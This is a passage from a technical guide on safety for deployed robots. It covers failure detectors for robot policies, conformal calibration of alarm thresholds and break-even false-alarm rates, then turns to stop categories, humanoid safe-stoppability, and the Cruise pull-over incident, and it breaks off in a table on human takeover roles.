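Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, measured how much accuracy a detector loses on a physical arm when the tasks are new. They report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged, so guessing gives 50 percent. In one group of tasks, SAFE reached 99 percent on tasks it had trained on and 80 percent on the others. Their own detector learns by comparing the most suspicious moment of a failed run with that of a successful one, and its accuracy fell less, from 97 to 91 percent. In simulation,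 they also tested a general vision-language model that judged the video. It reached 71 percent and took 2.3 seconds per judgement, while their detector reached 84 percent and took a thousandth of a second.

Detectors can also compare the robot's successive plans. At each step π0 plans 50 small movements, carries out five and then plans again, so most of the new plan covers the same moments as the old one. A method called STAC raises an alarm when the two plans differ too much over those moments. In its full form, STAC needs many sample plans at every step, which is slow with large models. It can also miss a robot that is consistently wrong. Ma and colleagues found that successive plans were very similar when a robot kept repeating a failed grasp.

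FIPER, the detector in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025), raises an alarm only when two warning signs appear together. The first is that the camera images are unfamiliar, which it checks with a form of out-of-distribution detection. This alone is not enough, because the robot may still complete its task. The second is uncertainty about what to do, which FIPER checks by sampling many plans for the same moment. If the plans fall into a few distinct groups, the robot may simply have several good options, such as picking up either of two blocks. Widely scattered plans are a worse sign.

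The researchers tested FIPER on three simulated tasks and two physical ones, folding a rope into a pretzel shape and pushing a chair. The version with the best overall score caught 91 percent of failures but also raised alarms in 35 percent of successful runs. A stricter threshold for raising alarms reduced false alarms to 16 percent of successful runs, but it also reduced detection to 72 percent of failures. When either warning sign alone could trigger an alarm, the same threshold caught 98 percent of failures but raised alarms in 82 percent of successful runs.

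*ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that tries to judge a movement before the robot makes it. One network scores the current image for signs of failure. A second uses that image and the proposed movements to predict how the scene will change, then scores the prediction. Either score can raise the alarm. When the researchers gave the second network movements from a different run of the same task, its balanced accuracy fell from 76.4 to 66.5 percent, so it does use the proposed movements.

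Liu and colleagues also compared all these approaches on the same recordings of a physical robot. This is fairer than comparing figures from separate papers, although one of the monitors they tested was their own. The table gives balanced accuracy in percent. The times include the 67 milliseconds that the robot's model takes to produce a plan.

| Monitor | Signal | Folding cloth | Stacking plates | Picking up cubes | Time per check |
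|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STAC | Disagreement between plans | 61 | 72 | 55 | 224 ms |
| FIPER | Unfamiliar images and uncertain plans | 51 | 76 | 80 | 225 ms |
| SAFE | Activations | 69 | 89 | 68 | 67 ms |
| ReAP | Current image and predicted consequences | 71 | 90 | 80 | 81 ms |

A monitor with a balanced accuracy of 80 percent could miss a fifth of the failures and interrupt a fifth of the successful runs. No monitor in the table is accurate enough to be the only protection against a serious failure.

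Simulated benchmarks may also overstate how well detectors work. Failed runs often continue until time runs out, while successful ones end early, so a detector can do well by measuring how long a run has lasted. In *RESCUE*, a simple step counter separated failed runs from successful ones perfectly. One monitor's AUROC fell from 98 to 64 percent when the researchers looked only at the early part of each run. Römer and colleagues similarly found that methods that add up their scores over time recognise failures mainly by their length, and so raise the alarm late.

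### Setting the threshold with conformal prediction

Most of these developers set their thresholds by conformal prediction, a statistical method that makes no assumption about how the scores are distributed. In its simplest form, it takes three steps:

1. Record *n* successful runs and note the highest failure score in each.
2. Sort these *n* scores from smallest to largest.
3. Choose a target false-alarm rate *α* and set the threshold at the *k*-th smallest score, where *k* is (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up.

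With 50 successful runs and a target of 10 percent, (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*) is 51 × 0.9 = 45.9, so the threshold is the 46th smallest score.

Suppose the next successful run and the first 50 could equally well have come in any order. The new run's highest score is then equally likely to take any of the 51 places in the ranking. The run causes a false alarm only if that score is in the top five, and the chance of that is 5/51, or 9.8 percent.

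The "+ 1" matters when there are few runs. Without it, the threshold in the example would drop to the 45th score, and the chance of a false alarm would rise to 6/51, or 11.8 percent. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) leaves out this correction, so it calls its false-alarm level approximate.

The number of successful runs also limits the false-alarm rate the method can guarantee. The highest threshold it can set is the highest score among the *n* successful runs, which gives a false-alarm chance of 1/(*n* + 1). *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) uses this threshold because its 19 successful runs are just enough for a 5 percent target. Römer and colleagues had only ten successful runs for each physical task, too few to guarantee a rate below about 9 percent, yet they averaged their results over targets from 1 to 10 percent. A target of 0.1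 percent would take 999 successful runs.

Even then, the guarantee holds only on average across all the sets of runs the supplier might have recorded. With a particular set of 50 runs, the true false-alarm rate could easily be 6 or 14 percent.

Scores often rise and fall during a normal run, so many detectors use a threshold that changes over time. A common method averages the scores of the successful runs at each moment and adds a margin wide enough to keep the chosen share of successful runs below the threshold from start to finish. The FIPER version that caught 91 percent of failures instead sets a separate percentile for each moment. This does not guarantee the chosen share over a whole run, because every successful run has many chances to cross the threshold, and Römer and colleagues say that their proof does not cover it.

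Because the method uses only successful runs, it puts no limit on missed failures. With the threshold above, a detector whose scores were random numbers unrelated to the robot would still keep false alarms to at most 10 percent, but it would catch only about one failure in ten. Römer and colleagues acknowledge that their bound concerns successes and that a bound on missed failures would require recorded failures. They chose not to rely on those because producing them can endanger the robot and its surroundings. The manager therefore can't infer from a supplier's "guaranteed" 10 percent how many dropped jars the monitor will miss.

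### When conditions differ from the calibration runs

The argument about the 51 places works only if the new run resembles the old ones. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) says that STAC's false-alarm bound holds only if there has been no shift since the calibration runs. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) lists reasons to expect a shift in practice, including worn hardware, drifting sensors, a changed environment and operators behaving differently. For the warehouse arm, new packaging or a half-empty shelf might cause such a shift.

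A monitor's false alarm rate can be much higher on new tasks. *RESCUE* reports that a SAFE-style monitor, set to give 5 percent false alarms on one set of runs, raised false alarms in 26.5 percent of successful runs on tasks that had been held back.

In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) studied such shifts in simulation and on a physical arm. They trained and calibrated SAFE under the original conditions, then tested it with clutter, different lighting, new objects and changed starting positions. Their F1 score combines the share of alarms that are real with the share of failures caught, and equals 1 for a perfect detector. The table shows the results on the physical arm at a target of 10 percent false alarms. The last row is for a rule that flags every run as a failure, which is useless in practice but scores well here because more than half the runs failed.

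| Detector | F1 with π0 | F1 with π0-FAST |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE, original conditions only | 0.17 | 0.63 |
| SAFECAST | 0.30 | 0.69 |
| Flag every run | 0.73 | 0.77 |

With π0, a score of 0.17 means that SAFE missed most of the failures. SAFECAST changes the scene or rewords the instruction, runs the robot again, and adds these runs to the training and calibration data. This helped with both models, but at this target the detector still scored below the rule that flags everything. Averaged over targets from 10 to 90 percent, SAFECAST scored higher than that rule with π0-FAST, 0.81 to 0.77, but a site could hardly use a detector that interrupts half its successful runs.

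The detector generally did worse when the researchers pooled further changes to the scene and the wording, such as different lighting and table textures, than when they used only added objects and reworded instructions. Separate runs with instructions *not* to do the task did not improve it either. The researchers say that their method does not restore the conformal guarantee under arbitrary shifts, and that performance may still drop when the robot meets a change unlike those in the added runs. The supplier should therefore calibrate the detector on the manager's own shelves and repeat this after any noticeable change. The operating-conditions monitor can help by reporting such changes.

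### How many alarms are real

The models in these tests fail often, but a robot fit to work overnight would have to fail far less, and this changes what an alarm means. Let *p* be the share of runs that fail, *d* the share of failures that trigger an alarm, and *f* the share of successful runs that do. The probability that an alarm is real is then

*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

Suppose the arm fails once in 1,000 runs, and the detector catches 95 percent of failures with a 5 percent false-alarm rate, which is better than most results above. Out of 100,000 runs, 100 fail and 95 of those trigger an alarm. The other 99,900 succeed, but 4,995 of them also trigger an alarm. Of the 5,090 alarms, 95 are real, or 1.9 percent. If the arm makes 1,000 picks a night, a person or another system has to handle about 50 alarms, of which one is real on average.

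In a laboratory test with OpenVLA, which failed in 46 percent of Ma and colleagues' runs, 94 percent of the same detector's alarms would be real. A high share of real alarms in a published test may therefore be due more to the robot's frequent failures than to the quality of the monitor.

For half the warehouse alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1 percent, and the detector would still have to catch 95 percent of failures at the stricter threshold. By the rule above, the supplier would need roughly 1,000 successful calibration runs to promise that false-alarm rate.

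Even if only 1.9 percent of alarms are real, an alarm is still informative, because the chance of failure was only 0.1 percent before it. Acting on every alarm may be sensible if the robot just takes a second look with its camera, but probably not if it has to abandon the job and start again.

### Measuring whether an intervention helps

*RESCUE* offers a way to test this. It ran two vision-language-action models, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, on two related sets of LIBERO tasks, one of which adds disturbances to the scenes. It recorded 1,562 runs, 262 of which failed, and saved the complete state of the simulator and the model every 8 or 10 steps. It then used these saved states to simulate what would have happened if the robot had acted differently, for a total of 128,340 branches.

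Starting from a saved state, the robot either continued as before or first ran a fixed recovery script. The script holds the arm still, lowers and opens the gripper if the last gripper command calls for it, pulls the arm back, and returns control to the model. The researchers called a state recoverable if, by a cautious estimate, the robot had at least a 50 percent chance of success in the time left. The last recoverable state in a run is the run's recoverability horizon. This standard for recoverability is much weaker than that of a Simplex design, where the fallback controller always keeps the robot safe from any state in the recoverable set.

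The results depended heavily on which responses were available. OpenVLA-OFT failed 66 times on the disturbed tasks. Of these runs, 14 contained a recoverable state if the robot could only continue, and 34 did if it could also use the script. The other 32 had no recoverable state with either response, however early an alarm came. Where both responses had a horizon, the script's was typically 40 steps later in a run of 220.

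The script didn't help with every model. With π0.5, 25 of 55 failures were recoverable with the script and 25 without it, and the typical horizon came earlier with the script. With a deliberately weakened version of OpenVLA-OFT, the script reduced the number of recoverable failures from 50 of 51 to 43. A supplier who adds a recovery routine to the arm therefore has to test it with the model that will run there.

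Alarms also tended to come late. When the robot simply continued, each monitor raised its alarm after the horizon in more than half of the failures where the researchers could compare the two times. But the horizon often passes early, so a late alarm does not necessarily indicate a flaw in the monitor. With OpenVLA-OFT, an alarm at a random moment would have been too late about 73 percent of the time.

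### The break-even false-alarm rate

The researchers then worked out when it pays to stop the robot and start the task again. They set the cost of one reset at 1 and chose the cost of a step so that a typical successful run costs 0.1. Stopping a doomed run saves the steps it would have wasted. Stopping a good run costs an unnecessary reset and another attempt. The two effects cancel out when the false-alarm rate equals

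*f*\* = *p*/(1 − *p*) × *dc*(*T* − *t*) / (Δ + *C*).

The table gives the values for OpenVLA-OFT on the disturbed tasks, using a monitor that raises an alarm when the gripper has hardly moved for a while.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| *p* | Share of runs that fail | 0.137 |
| *d* | Share of failures with an alarm | 0.879 |
| *c* | Cost of one step | 0.00103 |
| *T* − *t* | Steps saved by stopping a failed run | 220 − 133 = 87 |
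| Δ | One reset, plus the steps before the false alarm, minus the steps the run would have taken | 0.944 |
| *C* | Average cost of completing a task if nobody ever intervenes | 0.297 |

The formula gives a false-alarm limit of 0.159 × 0.0788 / 1.241, or about 1.0 percent. The monitor's actual false-alarm rate was 7.25 percent, so using it was worse than ignoring it. With π0.5, the limit was 0.45 percent and the actual rate was 7.04 percent.

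Even an ideal detector could raise few false alarms before it lost more than it saved. Recognising a failure at the first step would save all 220 steps of the run, equivalent to about 0.23 resets. A false alarm can waste the equivalent of up to 1.3 resets, nearly six times as much. Since there were about six successes for every failure, the ideal detector would break even with false alarms in at most 2.8 to 3.3 percent of successful runs with OpenVLA-OFT, and 2.0 to 2.4 percent with π0.5. The exact figure depends on when the false alarms occur and how long the interrupted runs would have taken.

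The real monitors passed 61 of 75 comparisons on conventional measures of accuracy and timing, but none was shown to cost less than never intervening with these two models. A rule that stopped OpenVLA-OFT at step 168, without any sensor, came closer to breaking even than the monitor in the table. When the researchers chose thresholds to minimise cost, five of eight combinations of monitor and response raised no alarms in the test.

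A SAFE-style monitor saved money in three of six tests with the weakened model, where failures were more common. Using alarms to trigger the recovery script instead of a reset cut the extra cost by a factor of between 3 and 13, but this still didn't establish a saving with the two main models. *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack* (2026) similarly uses SAFE-like predictions to start a simple recovery controller.

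The limit would be far stricter for the warehouse arm. With one failure per 1,000 runs and the other costs unchanged, the maximum false-alarm rate for an ideal detector under the formula is about 0.02 percent, or one in 5,000 successful runs.

These figures come entirely from simulations in one family of benchmarks. The researchers tested only two models and one recovery script. They also chose the penalties themselves, though the monitor in the table still produced a net loss when they valued a typical successful run at anything from 0.05 to 0.5 resets. All 262 failures were timeouts, and none involved damage or injury.

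The last limit matters most here, because the formula counts only time and resets. Suppose a dropped jar is as bad as ten resets and an ideal detector always prevents the drop. Adding that benefit to the formula raises the acceptable false-alarm rate at one failure per 1,000 runs from 0.02 percent to about 0.9 percent. The acceptable rate would be lower for a real detector, which misses some drops and reports others too late. *RESCUE* therefore doesn't justify ignoring an alarm when a failure could injure someone. But the detectors' miss rates are a good reason to rely on the limits on distance, speed and force, rather than on the detectors, to protect people.

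For ordinary task failures, the supplier can calculate the break-even rate from the site's logs. Liu and colleagues ran ReAP on the physical robot and recorded its alarms without acting on them, and the supplier can do the same with the warehouse arm while staff are still present. If the false-alarm rate exceeds the break-even rate, the manager should ask for a less disruptive response or a stricter threshold before letting alarms interrupt the robot's work.

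## Choosing how the robot stops

When a monitor raises an alarm worth acting on, the robot usually stops. It can injure someone by how it stops or by where it comes to rest, particularly if nobody will move it until morning. The calculations so far have assumed that the danger ends once the robot has stopped.

### The three stop categories

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, sorts stops into three categories by what happens to the motors' power. ISO 13850, the standard for emergency stops, permits only categories 0 and 1, and the risk assessment determines which to use.

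| Category | What happens | On the warehouse robot | Permitted as an emergency stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The machine cuts power to the motors at once | The motors go dead and the brakes clamp the wheels | Yes |
| 1 | The motors bring the machine to rest under control, then lose power | The robot slows in a straight line, then the brakes clamp | Yes |
| 2 | The motors bring the machine to rest and keep their power | The motors hold the wheels still, ready to move off | No |

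Category 0 depends on the least equipment, since no software has to work once the power is off. But a machine without power can keep moving. If the warehouse robot's brakes needed electricity, cutting the power would leave only friction to slow it. Slowing at 0.15 metres per second squared, it would coast 7.5 metres from full speed, ten times its normal braking distance. Designers therefore often fit brakes that a spring closes when the power fails.

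A category 1 stop is smoother, and the robot can steer while it slows. However, it relies on the motors and their electronics, and a fault in them may be the reason for the stop. The motor-drive standard IEC 61800-5-2 covers versions of this stop that monitor the deceleration and versions that cut the power after a fixed time, even if the machine is still moving. A wheeled robot with spring brakes is little affected if the power is cut too early, but a walking robot in mid-step would fall.

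Category 2 suits short pauses, such as when a cleaner crosses the aisle, because the motors stay powered and the robot can move off again immediately. Powered motors can also move the robot by mistake, so the safety system has to keep checking that the wheels are still and cut the power if they turn.

### Why an emergency stop cannot be the main protection

An emergency stop needs someone to press the button, so it cannot be the main protection for an unsupervised robot. ISO 13850, which covers machines in general, treats the emergency stop as a complement to other safeguards, never a substitute for them.

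Even when people are in the building, stopping the robot with a button is slow. Suppose a guard standing five metres from a wall button sees the robot heading for a colleague. The guard needs about a second to react and three more to walk to the button. The robot covers 6.2 metres in that time and needs another 1.2 metres to stop. If the only button is on the robot, a guard walking after it at 1.6 metres per second closes the gap by only ten centimetres each second.

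A protective stop avoids this delay because the robot's own safety system triggers it. It may occur dozens of times a night, and it can end automatically if the safety system can confirm that the cause has gone. Under the 2011 edition of ISO 10218, it may be a category 2 stop if the system monitors the standstill. An emergency stop overrides the machine's other functions and stays in force until someone deliberately resets it, and the reset alone must not restart the machine.

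Suppliers and researchers don't always distinguish the two terms. Rashid's monitor, for example, triggers an "emergency stop" by itself when it receives an emergency signal. The manager should check who or what triggers each stop in the supplier's documents and cross out those that need a person who won't be there. The button is still worth having for the cleaners and guards, but the safety case for the night shift can't rely on it.

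### When standing still does harm

A robot that halts in front of a fire door does harm only if a fire starts while it is there, so the risk grows with the time it stays. On an unattended site, that could be all night. A pavement delivery robot that halts in the road is in more immediate danger. At 1.5 metres per second, it needs 2.3 seconds to get from the middle of a seven-metre road to the kerb. If it stops in the middle and staff take ten minutes to arrive, it spends all ten minutes in traffic. Driving on may still be wrong if the robot stopped because its sensors failed, but the choice is between a short blind movement and a long wait in the road.

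Stopping can also release the load. If a robot arm loses power, a suction gripper may drop what it is holding, but a spring-closed gripper will not. A 10 kg bin that falls 1.5 metres lands with about 147 joules, enough to break a foot. Hard braking can also dislodge a load that simply rests on the robot. If the robot decelerates at 1.5 metres per second squared, a bin slides forward when the coefficient of friction beneath it is less than about 0.15, and a film of oil could reduce it that far.

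If the robot stops after pinning a security guard against a rack, its brakes will hold the guard there. ISO 13850 requires that an emergency stop not hinder the release of trapped people, and the 2011 edition of ISO 10218 requires that people be able to move a robot arm's joints without motor power. At night, the trapped guard may be the only person who can operate the release, so the release has to be within reach wherever the robot could pin someone. Backing away automatically would free a guard who is pinned upright but could injure one lying partly under the robot.

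These cases show how much a minimal risk condition depends on circumstances. "Minimal" means lower than the alternatives available at that moment, so the risk may still be high. The best position also depends on how long the robot has to stay there.

### The energy in a fall

A humanoid can't simply be switched off, because it needs power to balance. A moving body of mass *m* and speed *v* carries energy *mv*²/2, and one that drops through a height *h* releases *mgh*, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. For a 70 kg humanoid walking at 1 metre per second, the energy of motion is

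½ × 70 × 1² = 35 joules.

If it collapses and its centre of mass drops by 0.8 metres, the fall releases

70 × 9.81 × 0.8 ≈ 550 joules.

That is about 16 times as much. The robot would have to run at nearly 4 metres per second to have the same amount of kinetic energy. The floor and the robot's joints absorb part of the energy, so a person beneath the robot wouldn't receive all of it. Even so, a monitor that cuts power to a slow-walking humanoid could create a much greater hazard than the one it detected.

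The fall also extends the area in which people can be hurt. A robot 1.8 metres tall can hit something 1.8 metres from its feet when it falls, or further away if an arm is stretched out. The separation distances calculated for the warehouse robot are sufficient only if the danger ends when the robot stops travelling. For a humanoid that might fall while stopping, the supplier has to add the distance it can reach as it falls.

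A category 0 stop is therefore unsuitable for a standing humanoid with people nearby. Because the robot cannot stay upright without power, a category 1 stop works only if it reaches a pose that it can hold without power before the power goes off.

### Predicting whether a humanoid can stop safely

In March 2026, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the engineering company Siemens published a method for finding the states from which a humanoid can complete a stop. Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, call the method PRISM. They assume that the robot has a fixed fallback controller, which brings it to a stable standing pose with both feet on the ground and its arms at its sides. For a state *x*, they define

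*V*(*x*) is the probability that the robot, if it begins stopping in state *x*, reaches that pose within a time limit without falling, making a forbidden collision or violating a joint limit.

A state is safely stoppable if *V*(*x*) is at least *α*, a confidence level the engineers choose. The set of these states serves the same purpose as the recoverable set in a Simplex design, but being in the set guarantees only a probability of success. Which states belong to the set also depends on the fallback controller, because a robot that would fall if it tried to stand straight might still be able to kneel.

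No formula gives *V* for a robot with 29 joints, so the researchers estimated it from simulated stops. They recorded a robot's state at many moments during its task, loaded each state into a simulator and triggered the fallback controller there. They labelled a state safe if the robot reached the standing pose without incident, and unsafe if it fell or hit something. They then trained a neural network to predict the label from the state. Collecting these labels on a physical robot would have meant bringing it into each state and letting many of the stops fail.

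The network learns little from moments when stopping is obviously safe. PRISM therefore starts with three runs of the task, trains a first monitor and checks where that monitor's errors are largest. It then adds three runs at a time, taking many samples where the monitor does badly and few elsewhere, and retrains the monitor after each round.

The task was always for a Unitree G1, a humanoid just over four feet tall, to take an object from a cart on a conveyor, carry it to a marked area and put it down. The table compares PRISM with sampling at even intervals. The last two columns give the percentages of safe and of unsafe states that each monitor recognised.

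| States from | Sampling | Training runs | Labelled states | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | PRISM | 54 | 7,339 | 94.3 | 87.9 |
| Simulation | Even | 30 | 7,212 | 96.4 | 78.3 |
| Simulation | Even | 54 | 12,564 | 94.8 | 89.2 |
| Real robot | PRISM | 33 | 4,099 | 70.0 | 94.1 |
| Real robot | Even | 20 | 4,169 | 82.2 | 88.7 |
| Real robot | Even | 33 | 6,820 | 77.3 | 93.3 |

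In simulation, PRISM came close to the best result with about 42 percent fewer labels. Its advantage is less clear on the real robot. It recognised slightly more unsafe states than even sampling of 33 runs, but it also rejected more safe ones, and its average accuracy across the two kinds of state was lower, at 82 percent against 85. PRISM may simply have produced a more cautious monitor.

The real-robot figures come from five runs that were not used to train the monitor. States within a run closely resemble each other, so the runs provide far fewer independent tests than there are states. The physical G1 carried out the task, but the researchers determined whether a stop would have worked by replaying its recorded states in simulation. The 94.1 percent therefore measures how well the monitor agrees with the simulator, not how often the physical robot would have fallen or hit something.

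The share of unsafe states matters just as much to a manager. With even sampling, about 28 percent of the simulated states and 35 percent of the real-robot states were unsafe to stop in. By that measure, someone who pressed a stop button at a random moment of this task would have had about a one in three chance of causing a collision or a fall.

Most of these failures began in the arms. The fallback controller has no information about the surroundings and moves the arms to their default position even if the conveyor is in the way. Typically, the legs stayed still while the upper body hit something. The monitor's risk estimate rose sharply while the robot was picking up or putting down the object, and was low while it walked. A fallback controller that first withdrew the arm the way it came might therefore prevent more harm than a better monitor. Sun and colleagues suggest a similar approach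 for future work, in which a recovery movement brings the robot back to a stoppable state before the stop begins.

### What the monitor can be used for

The monitor's threshold determines how cautious it is. In a separate simulated test, the monitor recognised 94.1 percent of unsafe states and 93.6 percent of safe ones at one setting. At the strictest setting, it recognised 99.4 percent of unsafe states but only 62.1 percent of safe ones. At the loosest, it recognised 81.5 percent of unsafe states and 98.9 percent of safe ones. These settings ranged only from 0.47 to 0.57, so a small drift in the network's output could greatly change the monitor's behaviour. Lower thresholds were stricter in these results, although the paper's definition of *α* implies the opposite, so an engineer who followed the definition could adjust the monitor in the wrong direction.

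Sun and colleagues tested one monitor in simulation with altered joints, motors and floors, without retraining it. Changes to the joints and motors shifted its recognition rate for unsafe states by less than one percentage point, but higher floor friction reduced it from 88.8 to 74.7 percent. They explain that the robot's feet normally slip a little during a sudden stop, which uses up some of its momentum. On a floor with more grip, the feet stay in place and the robot tips over their edges.

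Higher friction also raised the share of states that were unsafe from 30.5 to 36.8 percent. The share of all states that were unsafe but that the monitor classified as safe therefore rose from about 3.4 to 9.3 percent. Unlike the wheeled robot, which was in danger when its brakes had poor grip, this humanoid was in more danger with good grip, so a new rubber mat could be enough to invalidate the monitor's predictions.

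It is harder to decide what should happen when the monitor reports that a stop is unsafe. Sun and colleagues propose that it trigger the fallback controller before the robot leaves the states from which it can stop safely. But the G1 had to pass through unsafe states to reach the conveyor, so a monitor that always stopped it beforehand would have prevented the task. On the real robot, the monitor wrongly flagged 30 percent of safe states as unsafe. If 35 percent of the states in those five runs were unsafe, as in the training data, it would have flagged just over half of all moments. The researchers have not yet connected the monitor to the switch that would act on its output. They argue that it could meet the requirements of SIL 2, but recognition rates on sampled states can't establish that.

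*Knowing Their Limits*, an article from CMU's Robotics Institute, explains that the monitor currently informs a person. The article also notes that moving to the standing pose may be risky when people surround the robot, the floor is slippery or uneven, or the robot is holding something. Once the robot reaches the pose, staff can attach it to a support harness and switch it off. On an unattended site, nobody would see the warning or bring the harness, so the robot would have to keep balancing until its battery ran low. A supplier could still use PRISM before deployment to find the moments in a task when a stop would fail, then redesign the task around them.

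### Digit and the choice between stopping, avoiding and sitting

Agility Robotics has dealt with the same problem in a commercial product, its humanoid Digit. The company's *Built for the Real World* recounts that the third version of Digit had only a remote emergency stop. Agility then added a safety controller outside the robot, and found that the robot would fall if communication with that controller failed. Stopping when the signal is lost is a good rule for a wheeled robot, but it created a new hazard for one that has to balance.

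Agility Robotics next added an onboard safety controller, a control pendant for customers' staff, and a category 1 stop that also takes effect when the connection is lost. The company concedes that these measures still did not guarantee the safety of people nearby, which is why the earlier models needed barriers.

Digit 5 is meant to work without them. Futurism's *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (2026) quotes the company's claim that the robot continuously monitors for people and responds by avoiding them, stopping or sitting down. Its technology chief, Pras Velagapudi, said the response depends on the kind of human presence the robot detects. In a promotional video, the robot drops to its knees when a person comes round a corner. This staged scene shows that the robot can make the movement, but not how often it detects people in time or loses its balance on the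 way down.

Sitting makes sense because it lowers the robot's centre of mass while the motors are still working, so a later loss of power releases less energy. This matters more for Digit 5 than for the 70 kg humanoid above. *Agility发布Digit 5人形机器人* (周, 2026) gives its weight as 129 kg and its height as 1.81 metres. A drop of 0.8 metres would release about 1,010 joules. A seated robot may also be able to wait for help without power, whereas a standing one depends on its battery, which lasts 90 minutes in use according to Claims Journal.

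Sitting down takes time, and the robot's knees, hips and arms sweep through the space around it. Once seated, it can't easily move out of anyone's way, and a guard can't push a 129 kg robot aside to clear an exit. The supplier would have to show how long the movement takes, how much room it needs, and what the robot does if a person is already too close for it to sit.

Koetsier (2026), in *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One*, describes further protection from a partner company, FORT Robotics. One part is a pendant that lets a person stop the robot at once, but it doesn't help if nobody is in the building. Another extends the robot's awareness beyond its own sensors, which could help at a blind corner. Early customers are due to receive Digit 5 in the first half of 2027, according to 周, so there is no record yet of how it performs among people without barriers.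 ISO 25785-1, a standard for robots that balance, is also still a draft.

### When pulling over made an injury worse

The clearest case of a harmful attempt to reach a minimal risk condition involved a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. On the night of 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw the pedestrian into the taxi's path. The taxi braked hard but struck the pedestrian before stopping.

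The taxi then moved again, trying to pull over with the pedestrian underneath, according to the 24 October order in which California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits. The taxi travelled about 20 feet and reached 7 miles per hour before its final stop, with the pedestrian still under it.

Cruise explained why in the recall report it filed in November with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US vehicle safety regulator. The taxi's collision detection software registered the impact but classified it as a collision from the side, and it responded to that kind of collision by pulling over out of the traffic. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and changed the software so that a taxi in the same circumstances would stay where it was.

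Pulling over is reasonable after a light knock from the side, because a car that stays in its lane may cause a second crash. The software detected the collision, and the car was able to pull over. The failure was that the software started the manoeuvre without establishing that nobody was under or against the car, which was necessary for pulling over to be safe. A system that treated this condition as "unknown" could have kept the car still until a person had looked.

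Cruise estimated in the recall report that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury might recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Ordinary test driving is unlikely to reveal an event that rare, so engineers have to look for it deliberately, by asking who could be hurt by each movement after a stop if the software has misjudged the situation.

The warehouse robot's fire-door rule has the same flaw. Suppose the robot knocks over a guard by the door and stops on top of the guard's leg. After 40 seconds, the rule would make it drive to a clear bay, dragging the guard with it. The rule must also require that the robot has registered no contact or unexplained jolt since it last moved freely, and it must treat a missing reading as a reason not to move.

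### Choosing a stop for each situation

The supplier and the site manager can decide together how the robot should stop on each stretch of the route and at each stage of the task.

1. List the situations in which a stop could begin. Include what the robot is carrying, what the arm is doing, how much grip the floor gives and who could be close by.
2. For each situation, work out what happens under each stop category, including what happens to the load.
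3. Choose a final state that the robot can hold until someone arrives. If help takes eight hours, a pose that drains the battery in 90 minutes doesn't qualify.
4. If the robot has to move to reach that state, write down what must be true before it does. If any of these conditions is unknown, the robot stays still.
5. Decide which response takes priority when two apply at once.
6. Where no stop is acceptable, change the route or the task so that the situation can't arise.

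For the warehouse robot and its arm, part of the result might look like this.

| Situation | Response | Final state | Condition for moving again |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person comes too close | Category 2 protective stop | Still, with the motors on | The scanner has a clear view and the person has gone |
| The scanner fails | Category 1 protective stop | Brakes on, warning light on | A person has checked the scanner |
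| The robot is blocking a fire door, and its sensors work | Drive slowly to a clear bay, then a category 1 stop | Parked in the bay | The way out is free |
| The robot may have touched someone | Category 1 protective stop and a call for help | Brakes on | A person has looked around and under the robot |
| The arm's failure detector raises an alarm while it holds a jar, with nobody near | Set the jar down, then a category 1 stop of the arm | Gripper empty, arm folded | A check of the shelf finds nothing loose |

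If the scanner fails while the robot is in front of a fire door, or the robot may have touched someone there, the robot has to stay where it is and block the exit. As with broken motors, no way of stopping solves this problem, so the sixth step applies.

The robot may also have to stop because its permission has changed, even without a fault or danger, for instance when a manager closes the aisle it is working in. Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, points out that stopping an action midway can create risks, and recommends an approved way to end each action early. For example, the arm could put the jar back before folding. Someone should approve each of these procedures in advance and record how quickly the withdrawal of permission reaches the motors.

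### Testing the stops

Gill-Lakhowal also recommends withdrawing permission at random points and comparing the robot's behaviour with the approved plan. The warehouse robot's supplier can do this by having software trigger stops at random times during ordinary work, with dummies in place of people and ballast in the bins. For each stop, the supplier records how far the robot travelled, whether the load stayed in place, where the robot ended up and whether it met every condition before moving again. Even after 300 independent stops without a failure, the true failure rate could still be about 1 percent.

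Stops triggered at random times mostly test common situations, so the supplier should also trigger stops at the worst moments, such as in a turn with a full load, on a ramp, or with the arm deep in a shelf. PRISM's method of focusing on states where predictions fail could help find these moments. For a humanoid, most of these tests have to be run in simulation. The supplier should repeat a sample of them on the physical robot in a harness to check whether the simulated falls and collisions match real ones.

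The cause of the stop should also vary. Pressing the button checks only the button's circuit, so the tests should include unplugging the scanner, cutting the network connection, crashing the monitor's software and switching off the main power. After each of these, the robot should reach its planned final state without help. To test for the Cruise failure, the supplier can lay a dummy partly under the stopped robot, feed the software a false report of a light knock from the side, and check that the robot doesn't move.

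The robot's final stopped state needs a separate test. The supplier can leave the robot fully loaded on the steepest part of its route for as long as it might have to wait, then check whether it has rolled or dropped anything, and whether it still has enough power to run its warning light and call for help.

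## Deciding what a person can be asked to take over

Several of the planned stops end with a call for help. The person who answers might be a guard in the building or a contractor on another continent, and a supplier can call either arrangement human oversight. The manager's main concern is how long the robot can safely wait for that person.

### Four jobs for a person

The table separates four jobs that people do for robots. Its last column concerns the safety argument, and courts may divide responsibility differently.

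| Job | Time available | Information needed | Who answers for a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate takeover: stop or steer a moving robot before it does harm | A few seconds at most | A live view of the surroundings and of what the robot is about to do | The supplier, if even an attentive person would be too slow; otherwise the person and their employer |
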